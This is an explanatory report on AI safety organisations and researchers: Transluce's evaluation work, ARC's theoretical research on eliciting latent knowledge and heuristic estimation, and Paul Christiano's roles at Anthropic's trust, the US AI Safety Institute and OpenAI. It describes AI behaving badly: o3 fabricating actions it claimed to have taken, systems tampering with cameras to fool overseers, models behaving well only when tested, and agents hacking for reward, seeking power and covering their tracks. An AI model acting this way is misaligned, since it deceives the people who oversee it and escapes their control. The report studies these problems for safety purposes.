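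Transluce says more than 25 organisations were using its tool Docent when it appealed for donations. They included Anthropic, where Steinhardt's 2016 co-authors Amodei and Olah work, and Thinking Machines, where his co-author Schulman works. Anthropic also used Docent in safety checks before releasing Claude 4. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release and found that the model persistently invented actions it claimed to have taken for users, much as early versions of ChatGPT had done.

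Transluce is also building tests of harmful manipulation under contract to the European Union's AI Office, which oversees AI models. The office is a customer whose interests differ from those of the companies.

Transluce's closest work with a developer began in November 2026. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week trial in which Transluce staff work at OpenAI's offices. They are to examine how well the company's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and report to OpenAI and the public. Checking the tests is a good use of outsiders, because a company that relies on a bad test may honestly believe an unsafe model is safe. But the trial is narrow, since it lasts only six weeks and depends on OpenAI's agreement.

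### Who pays, and who grants access

According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The donations were unconditional. The companies themselves gave nothing, and Transluce says it has never carried out a paid evaluation. It refuses money that would give a donor editorial control or prevent it from researching any topic.

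These rules are sensible, and few organisations publish such figures about themselves. Still, 38 per cent is a large share to receive from people whose wealth depends on the companies Transluce examines. Donors can influence Transluce without asking for anything, because it knows who might stop giving after a damaging report. In its appeal, Transluce put earned revenue at about 20 per cent of its funding. It hopes to turn that into a sustainable business, which would make it rely less on donors and more on customers.

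*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticised the group of organisations to which Transluce belongs. Twelve of them form the AI Evaluator Forum, which called in September for AI companies to let in "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman objected that many of the members share staff and advisers. For example, a board member of METR had been a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman also objected that these members have grown on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long worried about AI.

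According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The forum's standard for independent evaluations requires a conflict-of-interest policy, so Transluce is following rules that it helped to write. That may be unavoidable in a new field, but an outside body would be a more convincing judge. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one that would accredit and fund evaluators. It objects that safety claims still rely entirely on companies' own tests or on evaluators the companies choose.

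Transluce does some work that needs no company's permission. According to its *Research* page, it reported in September 2026 that AI agents had targeted American and Canadian government websites. It also publishes volunteers' findings about agents on the public internet. In October one volunteer described an agent that seemed to be answering an exam question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner, with its code split across 42 web addresses. Outsiders could not tell which model it was or who was running it.

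## Christiano's theoretical research at the Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) to work on theory. He wanted alignment methods that would still work on AI far more capable than any that existed, and he thought a few people could look for them with pen and paper. By 2026 ARC could predict the average output of some untrained networks using less computation than running them would take, but it could not yet explain even very small trained ones to its own satisfaction.

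### Why he left OpenAI

*Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC on 27 April as a new nonprofit with Christiano as its only researcher. A few days later, answering questions online in *AMA* ("ask me anything"), he said he had left OpenAI largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical problems. He had always expected to return to them, and he didn't think OpenAI was the best place to work on them. He would probably have left sooner if he had not had to manage the alignment team after Irving's departure.

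Christiano left OpenAI within weeks of Amodei's group and said this was not a complete coincidence. Many of the people he used to talk to had gone, so he had less to gain by staying. The departures had also shaken up OpenAI's safety work, so it seemed a good time to change who ran his team, though he admitted that this might be a rationalisation.

Christiano still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to align current models, work that Leike now led there. He thought companies would need such teams even if alignment turned out to require big new ideas, because somebody would have to test and adopt them. He hoped companies would adopt ARC's own ideas, so he had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. But his explanation fits what he did next. He spent months working alone on theory, when he could presumably have followed his friends to Anthropic.

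### Research with pen and paper

Christiano's 2021 essay *My research methodology* describes how he worked. He would think of a method for training an AI system, then try to tell a plausible story in which it produced a system that deliberately deceived its developers. If the story survived closer inspection, he dropped the method and looked for another. He also dropped a method if it would make the AI much more expensive than an unsafe competitor.

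This research needs very little equipment. A researcher can reject a method by imagining one way it could fail, without building anything. The imagined models can be very simple, since a method meant for the worst case should handle those too. Christiano estimated a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that survived every imagined failure. He planned to hire about two researchers in 2021. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* page, ARC had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, less than a hundredth of what Open Philanthropy had recommended for OpenAI in 2017.

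### The diamond and the camera

That December, ARC published its first major report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It asks how to make a model report information that it uses in its predictions but does not show in its output. The report illustrates the problem with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery.

The system contains a predictor that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the system searches for actions that lead to such videos. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one.

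A predictor that correctly forecasts the misleading video must have accounted for the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. The researchers therefore imagined attaching a second output, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They would train it on simple cases, where people can be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answered truthfully in difficult ones.

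This may fail because two different reporters would do equally well in training. One, the direct translator, converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer. The other, the human simulator, predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
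|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fools the camera | No | Yes |

The training data contain only the first two rows, so they don't favour the direct translator. If people sometimes label a video wrongly, training will favour the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

One proposed fix is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that nothing is wrong. The operator knows about the exploit and supplies the correct label. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training should push it towards answering truthfully.

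The fix fails because training could instead produce a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks for all 100 weaknesses. This reporter would answer every training question correctly. But a more capable AI system might exploit some property of transistors that no human understands, and the reporter would then answer that the diamond was safe.

Christiano and his co-authors also supposed that people had AI assistants, trained by debate or similar methods, to help them understand the world, and that the training worked as well as anyone could hope. They concluded that the assistants might still not be enough, because ordinary training may discover useful facts about the world much more efficiently than any process that also explains them to people. Christiano had helped invent debate at OpenAI, and he was now working on a problem that he expected to remain even if his earlier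 proposals succeeded.

Several other fixes penalised the human simulator for being complicated or slow, but the three authors found counterexamples to all of them. They had the most hope for a penalty on computing time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to reconstruct a person's reasoning from scratch. They could not rule out that some training data would make this advantage decisive.

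ARC offered prizes for outside proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describes one that received an honourable mention. This proposal used pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so the proposal would reward reporters whose answers differ.

The report expressed optimism about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem was hard, but no solution came. The research group EleutherAI also took up the problem, and its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* noted that in practice researchers mostly just ask a model what it thinks.

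### From knowledge to estimates

By late 2022 ARC was working on a more mathematical question. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) sought a precise account of heuristic arguments, the reasoning mathematicians use to estimate an answer they can't prove. ARC's later paper *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) gives the basic rule of this reasoning as presuming that two quantities are independent unless there is an argument to the contrary.

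Prime numbers provide a simple example. Around one million, roughly one number in 13.8 is prime. If a number and the number two above it were independent, both would be prime about once in 13.8 × 13.8, or 190, cases. But a prime that large is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about one in 95. Similar arguments about divisibility by 3, 5 and so on would adjust the estimate further.

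Christiano, Neyman and Xu used the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that produces an estimate from such arguments. Their main open problem was to find one that accepts sound arguments and rejects spurious ones. The 2024 paper added the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that an estimate was probably too low, it should already have produced a higher one.

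Researchers usually estimate how often an AI model does something by sampling, which means running it on many inputs and counting. Sampling may miss very rare behaviour, and it can mislead if the model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the behaviour from the network's weights instead. It has described this as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program does what it should.

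*Competing with sampling*, a summary of ARC's progress report from November 2025, gives an example of how much effort this could save. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. All three hold together once in 10<sup>18</sup> inputs, so a tester would need about that many trials to see one case. If researchers understand the model well enough to know that the conditions are independent, they can measure each one separately with about three million samples, or nine million in total, and multiply the results. The saving depends on that independence, and a model that was planning something might well bring about all three conditions at once.

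### What ARC can estimate so far

ARC's current research is based on a 2025 conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to this conjecture, for any network architecture and any level of precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 personal account from ARC, the researcher Mike Winer explained that such a method must never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

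A single artificial neuron shows why calculating can be better than sampling. If the neuron passes on positive numbers, turns negative ones into zero, and receives random inputs from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, and reducing that error to a tenth would take 100 times as many inputs.

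In a full network, each layer's output is the next layer's input. ARC's method therefore carries forward the mean and spread of each layer's values, along with further numbers, called cumulants, that capture the shape of their distribution. Including more cumulants usually makes the final estimate more accurate. ARC's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows by proof and experiment that the method takes substantially less computation than sampling for wide multilayer perceptrons, a simple standard kind of network. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the work. ARC and the company AIcrowd have since launched a public contest to improve the method.

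These networks are untrained, however, so their random weights contain none of the plans or learned skills that a safety researcher needs to find. ARC hopes to follow a network throughout its training, note each new piece of structure as it forms, and use these notes to correct the estimate, because it might be impossible to work out the structure from the finished network alone. If this works, developers could estimate the chance that a model does something catastrophic and train the model to reduce that chance.

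Winer acknowledged that ARC does not have one non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and he wrote that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". One of the plan's most ambitious parts is a detector for cases where a model gets good results for the wrong reasons. This part is the closest to the problem of the guarded diamond, and Winer could not begin to explain how it would work.

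### How METR grew out of ARC

ARC also had a team that tested companies' models. In a March 2023 post on LessWrong, the researcher Beth Barnes described ARC's tests for dangerous abilities in OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The team, then called ARC Evals, became a separate nonprofit that year and is now METR, whose staff began working inside Anthropic in October 2026. Barnes led the nonprofit, and Christiano remained head of ARC.

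Christiano served as an adviser and board member at METR but no longer has any connection with it, according to METR's *Paul Christiano* page. Longterm Wiki's *Personnel* page, a secondary source, links his absence from those roles to his job at the US AI Safety Institute.

METR gives no reason for the separation on that page, but the two kinds of work have very different needs. Testing new models requires access from the companies, engineers to build the tests, and results in time for a release. ARC's theorists needed none of these and might work for years without a result. ARC's *Full-time researchers* page lists five people, including Christiano, fewer than METR has working inside Anthropic.

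ARC also faced a possible conflict of interest. Christiano had said in 2021 that ARC might consult for AI companies to help them use its methods. If ARC then tested those companies' models, it would be partly evaluating its own work.

### Is ARC studying the right systems?

Because ARC chose to work without frontier models, it may have been solving problems that those models don't have. In the 2021 report, both the vault's predictor and the people watching it reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities, but large networks don't work so neatly. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that the diamond problem made sense philosophically but was hard to turn into experiments on current models.

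Christiano and his co-authors replied that they were looking for counterexamples, which only have to be possible. It would be strange for a method to work on a messy model but fail on a tidy one, and Christiano knew of no alignment method that depended on the model being messy. Failure on a tidy model is therefore a reason to doubt the method on any model.

That is a good reason to distrust a method, but it doesn't show how likely the method is to fail. ARC could reject a method that would have worked on every model anyone actually builds. Christiano accepted much of this in 2021. He thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that only experiments mattered, and he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time. He expected that even a good theoretical method would need far more practical work than theory before anyone could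 rely on it.

By 2026 Christiano had a further argument against waiting for frontier models to fail. In *Returning to ARC*, he wrote that nothing conceptually surprising separates a model that hacks into Hugging Face for reward from one that tries to overthrow the US government. He saw the second as the same behaviour in a more capable model, so he doubted that watching it would suggest a remedy. He also expected people to be very busy by then, with AI speeding everything up and emergencies taking most of the attention that a new approach would need.

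One commenter on the post raised a different difficulty, which is that information about a model's weights cannot settle whether an action is aligned, because that depends on what somebody wanted and on the circumstances. In another exchange there, about AI that plays chess, Christiano said that ARC's methods would never show directly that a model was not trying to win, but that their estimate of its chance of winning would fall in games where it was not trying. Likewise, the estimated chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over. This is a reasonable answer for disasters that people would recognise afterwards. It helps less where people disagree about what they want, and Winer called that question the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

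### Christiano's return

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, after working in government. An earlier MATS profile, *Paul Christiano*, describes him as a former head of ARC, so he had given up the post before then. Jacob Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

Christiano described ARC's plan as two bets. The first was that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely because mathematicians and physicists have nearly always found one eventually. The second, which he gave less than even odds, was that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent, and estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

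He made these modest claims while recruiting staff, and he was equally modest about results. In reply to a comment, he said that ARC could not yet succeed with even the simplest networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo models, one of which has only 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone.

Christiano thought other approaches had problems too. In August he guessed there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods of alignment and control would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. Patel interviewed him in November and wrote in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

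The two estimates can both be right, because several methods that are each doubtful can be fairly promising together. If three methods each had a 40 per cent chance of working, independently of one another, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one worked. Christiano thinks the methods would tend to fail together, which lowers that figure. Superintelligence is also a harder test than AI that is only broadly superhuman.

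ARC's larger problem may be time. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. He had written in August that if ARC's bet was going to fail, there was a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC is trying to work faster by having AI do more of its mathematics. It also advertised for an engineer whose duties include securing access to models and computing power, which Christiano barely needed when he started.

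## Christiano's roles in government and on oversight boards

Since 2023, Christiano has held three positions that gave him some say over what AI companies build or release, which his theoretical work does not give him. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors. In April 2024 he joined the US AI Safety Institute to test companies' models. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

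Someone in an oversight role needs to know what a company is doing and have the power to make it act differently, but doesn't have to invent a safety method. At Anthropic and in government, Christiano could expect to have more information than power to act on it.

### Electing Anthropic's directors

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors choose the chief executive. When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it argued that this pushes directors to put shareholders' money first, although AI might do great harm to people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh such harm against profit, but nobody can force them to. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate", and that he knew of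 no way for the public to sue.

Anthropic created the Trust so that some directors would also answer to people with no money in the company. The Trust has places for five trustees. It holds a special class of stock that has almost no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors. At first, they controlled one of the five board seats. According to Israel and the incorporation documents that TIME saw, they would control a second seat from July 2024 and a third, enough for a majority, from that November.

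The trustees also get advance notice of actions that could greatly change the business. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three lawyers who helped design the Trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that trustees may ask for any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Christiano, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, and the heads of three charities. Christiano was the only alignment researcher among them. He had no financial interest in the company, but Amodei had been his manager at OpenAI. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose any new trustees themselves, but they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about the appointments.

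Christiano told TIME by email that he had resigned before starting his government job in April 2024. He doesn't seem to have said more in public, but staying would have been an obvious conflict of interest. The institute was going to test AI companies' models, and he could not credibly have judged Anthropic's while helping to choose its directors.

Christiano had left the Trust by late May 2024, when Anthropic announced the first director the trustees had elected, Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. Christiano may have had a part in the search, but nobody has said so. Anthropic praised Kreps mainly for his experience building technical businesses. It also announced that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy.

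### How much the Trust can do

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and five days later, under pressure from Microsoft, other investors and the staff, OpenAI took him back. Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same could happen there. Israel reassured investors that it could not, partly because even the directors the Trust elects have legal duties to stockholders. Those duties are also a reason to worry that these directors might not stop a profitable but dangerous release.

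Stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong, and says the required majority grows as the Trust gains power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Outsiders therefore can't check how hard it would be to overrule the trustees.

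The Trust was also slow to use its power. It was due to control a majority of seats in late 2024, but Anthropic did not announce that the Trust's appointees were a majority of the board until April 2026, after the trustees chose Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis. By October the Trust controlled four of seven seats, but one of them was vacant. According to loops, the chief executive breaks ties, so Amodei would have decided any vote that split the Trust's three directors from the other three.

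No alignment researcher remained among the trustees by then. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed them as Stubbs, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the heads of a health charity and a security think tank. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. His move shows a weakness in the rule about money, because a trustee who owns no shares may still hope for a job at the company.

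Anthropic's stock-market listing gave its founders another source of control. Under its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven founders, who include Amodei and Olah, gets a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors outside the Trust's control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust, which would run the company only after enough founders had left. He also thought the Trust looked designed for good governance rather than AI safety. The list of trustees supports that view, though a former central banker may be better than an alignment researcher at judging whether executives are telling the truth about a risk.

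### Joining the government

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Christiano its head of AI safety on 16 April 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director.

NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) describes his duties as designing and running tests of frontier models, with a focus on abilities that matter for national security, and advising on how to conduct the tests and reduce the risks they found. This work was close to what ARC's evaluation team had done before it became METR, but further from his own research, because testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon reveals little about whether the model is deceiving its developers.

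Before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. They feared that his ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said that the department had rushed him through the hiring process, and the order reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

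VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous people with "direct knowledge of the situation" and didn't say whether they worked at NIST. It reported threats to resign but no actual resignations. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists replied that Biden's executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He also pointed out that NIST had to hire quickly to meet the order's tight deadlines.

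Kaushik had some sympathy for the scientists, however. NIST is known for careful measurement, and it now had to test general-purpose models for hypothetical risks, with no established method. He said it would be a shame if the appointment drove out its best scientists. The task's novelty counts partly in Christiano's favour, because he had already started one of the few groups to attempt it. The reported objections did not mention that he had worked for OpenAI and been a trustee at Anthropic, a more ordinary concern given that the institute was about to test both companies' models.

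### What the institute could and could not do

Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal. The agreements were its main achievement in Christiano's first year and gave a public body access that most outside researchers lacked. The institute could also work with national security agencies, which have knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit tester can't easily get.

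But companies took part voluntarily, and the agreements did not let the institute block a release. It could warn a company or other officials about a dangerous model. Stronger action would have to come from the company or another part of the government.

The institute also depended on who was president. Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order soon after returning to office in January 2025, and Kelly left the next month. Fortune (2025) then called the institute "effectively done for" and reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

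In June 2025 the Commerce Department kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it industry's main contact in the government for testing and for joint research on "harnessing and securing" commercial AI. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration gave CAISI 17 assignments, including voluntary standards, security research and comparisons of American and foreign AI.

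The center's work changed less than its name. It still tests leading models before release, and companies still take part voluntarily. One of its teams studies the security of AI agents, including reward hacking, so part of the 2016 agenda continued after a new administration removed "safety" from the center's name. The center may be reluctant to embarrass an industry it is supposed to help, but it would have that problem under any name because it depends on companies to grant access voluntarily.

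Chris Fall became the center's director in April 2026 and resigned three months later, Axios reported. A Commerce Department official said his appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in on 30 June, took over as acting director. At the end of September, none of the center's six teams was hiring.

It is hard to say how much Christiano accomplished there. The OpenAI Foundation credits him with evaluating frontier models under two administrations, and he stayed on from one to the next, which suggests that officials of both parties found him useful. But the center writes many of its reports and briefings for other parts of the government, so the public can't see whether his tests changed any company's plans.

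### From head of AI safety to adviser

Sources differ about Christiano's later position. In September 2026, 凤凰网's Chinese article *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* called him the head of CAISI, a post he does not appear to have held. The OpenAI Foundation called him a senior technical adviser at the same time. NIST's page still listed him as head of AI safety, but NIST had not updated it since April 2024.

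One version of his profile at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, lists him as a technical adviser at CAISI, a name the center received in June 2025. A later version adds his return to ARC, which happened in August 2026. He had therefore become an adviser by August 2026, well before OpenAI's announcement, but none of these sources gives the exact date or indicates whether he asked for the change.

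### The seat at OpenAI

On 9 September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter. The committee oversees safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, including OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells its models.

Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, states that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, such as Astra, which had come out the week before. This is the committee's strongest known power, and much more than Christiano had at CAISI, which can test a model but not block its release, or at Anthropic, where he could only help choose the people who might block one.

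Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the nonprofit and OpenAI itself. According to the Foundation, he is only an observer on the company's board, so he can follow the discussions but cannot vote.

He also remained an adviser at CAISI, but the Foundation said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second restriction covers models from every company, and NIST had originally hired him to evaluate models. The recusals deal with the most serious conflict of interest, but they also mean the government can no longer use him for the work he was best known for there. The effect of this loss depends on how much testing he was still doing as an adviser, which nobody has made public.

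### Why he took it

On the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) explained in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* why he was joining. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, but he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

Christiano first argued that AI progress could speed up. OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to do all the work of AI research within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, each improvement in training would produce more and better automated researchers, which would find further improvements. He wrote that the evidence was very uncertain, but that this loop might overcome a shortage of computers and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In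 that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

The second part is that agents trained to get as much reward as they can may learn to get more by seeking power, escaping human control and covering their tracks. Researchers had long considered this possible in theory, and Christiano thought the incidents of 2026 showed that it was more than a theory. This is the reward hacking that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described in 2016, but in systems that can do far more damage.

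Christiano believed that reducing the risk to an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, but he also thought developers could do a good deal alone. They could improve their safeguards, slow down when necessary, publish evidence about the risks and work towards shared standards. His belief that developers could do this justifies his board seat, because if only governments could reduce the risk, he would have had better reason to keep evaluating models for a government.

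### Two estimates of the risk

In a footnote to the September statement, Christiano estimated the risk of losing control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three. He said the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and did not come from a precise model. They imply that he expected the yearly risk to rise, since if control is not lost in the first year, the risk over the following two is about 11.5 per cent, or roughly 6 per cent a year.

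In November he told Patel that the danger in the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported this as an estimate of about 10 per cent in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano thought the risk was significantly more than 10 per cent if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. A week earlier, at a lecture in Toronto, he had called an AI takeover a high risk within three years.

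Christiano's November answer is consistent with his September estimate of 4 per cent, so it doesn't show that his estimate had more than doubled in two months. He gave no new number in November but compared 1 per cent with 10 per cent, and 4 per cent is proportionally closer to 10 (two and a half times) than to 1 (four times). In September he was estimating the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", while in November Patel asked him about AI taking over or disempowering humanity. The two events are very similar, but he did not say that they were the same.

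Christiano had probably become more worried, though. According to Constantin, he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

### Is the seat cover for OpenAI?

OpenAI appointed Christiano, a well-known critic of the industry, while it was facing criticism over its agents' break-ins. Kolter had said nothing publicly about the incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. Begeek's *Paul Christiano rejoint OpenAI en pleine crise sur la sécurité* (2026) called the appointment a very political signal, and not a reassuring one. 凤凰网 left open whether it would really strengthen safety or was another public relations exercise.

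Neither article includes evidence about how the committee works, but the suspicion is reasonable. Christiano's membership gives OpenAI some credibility from the start, but it helps the public only if he changes a decision. The Foundation used his reputation in its announcement, describing him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are good enough. The Foundation also owns a large stake in the company, so a decision that hurts OpenAI's business reduces the Foundation's wealth.

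Christiano anticipated part of this objection. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He has continued to speak publicly since joining, and in November he said that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they had better security. He told Patel that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, somebody could steal its methods and continue the work. He thought fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly a year.

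Christiano has asked OpenAI to stop its central research, and a company seeking protection from criticism would probably have preferred a director who didn't. But he said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board, and he admitted that few people shared his position. His statements therefore show that he is still independent, but not that OpenAI is taking his advice.

The best argument for Christiano taking the seat is that someone else will hold it if he doesn't. The committee will decide on releases whether or not any member understands how a model might deceive its testers, and he has spent longer on that question than almost anyone. He can also ask for information that an outside critic would never see. I think these advantages outweigh the credibility he lends OpenAI, provided he is willing to resign and say why if the committee ignores him.

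His larger difficulty is that a veto over releases may come too late. In the scenario he fears most, a company uses its best models internally to build better ones, and the danger arises before anyone asks the committee to approve a product. The committee's authority over security and safety practices might cover such use, but the Foundation did not say in its announcement whether the committee can halt training or research. Christiano told Patel that companies' risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things were starting to go wrong, and noticing is now partly his job. Altman's dismissal in 2023 also showed that even a board with clear legal power may be unable to use it when staff and investors object.

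## Whether the moves show what the authors believed

Christiano explained his position at OpenAI in writing on the day he took it. The other authors mostly wrote a sentence or two about their moves, or nothing, so readers have to infer much of what they believed from where they went. For example, a safety researcher who joins a frontier company presumably thinks that safety research needs such a company.

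But researchers who don't hold this belief join the same companies. Suppose that 60 per cent of the believers join one, and that 40 per cent of the others do too, for the pay or to be with friends. An observer who started by putting the chance that a particular researcher was a believer at 50 per cent should raise it only to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4), or 60 per cent, after seeing the move. These percentages are invented, but there is some real evidence of how often people join the same companies for computing power, money or friendship, or out of ordinary restlessness.

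### Computing power

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Universities produced one on their own and five in partnership with companies. The data come from Epoch AI, whose staff select models that are advanced, historically important or widely cited, so the count doesn't cover every model. The imbalance is fairly new. From 2014 to 2025, Berkeley contributed to 20 notable models and Anthropic to 13.

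Some arithmetic gives an idea of the gap in resources. McCandlish put most of Anthropic's 2026 training runs below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common AI processor, manages roughly 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training. A university group with 100 of these chips would need

10<sup>26</sup> / (100 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds

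or about 80 years, for a run of that size. A company with 100,000 chips would need about a month.

Corporate research also gets more attention. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that companies generally publish fewer papers on generative AI than universities but have an outsized influence, and that their lead in total citations is even greater in safety and reliability research.

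But many people who could work for companies don't. The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22 per cent between 2022 and 2024. According to a summary of the full *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the new graduates went into academia rather than industry. They either did not need that much computing power or cared more about something else.

The desire for computing power is also hard to separate from belief as an explanation for the moves. Amodei thinks safety researchers must work on the most capable models, so for him wanting computers and believing that the research needs them are nearly the same thing. The two explanations can be distinguished only when somebody wants the computers for another purpose or moves to a place with fewer of them, as Schulman did in 2025 when he left Anthropic for a startup.

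### Money

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before, *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (ABC News, 2026) gave the company's target as $1.4 trillion. Anthropic sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of $79 billion. Existing shareholders sold fewer than 24 million shares in the offering, so most of what the founders and staff own still depends on the share price.

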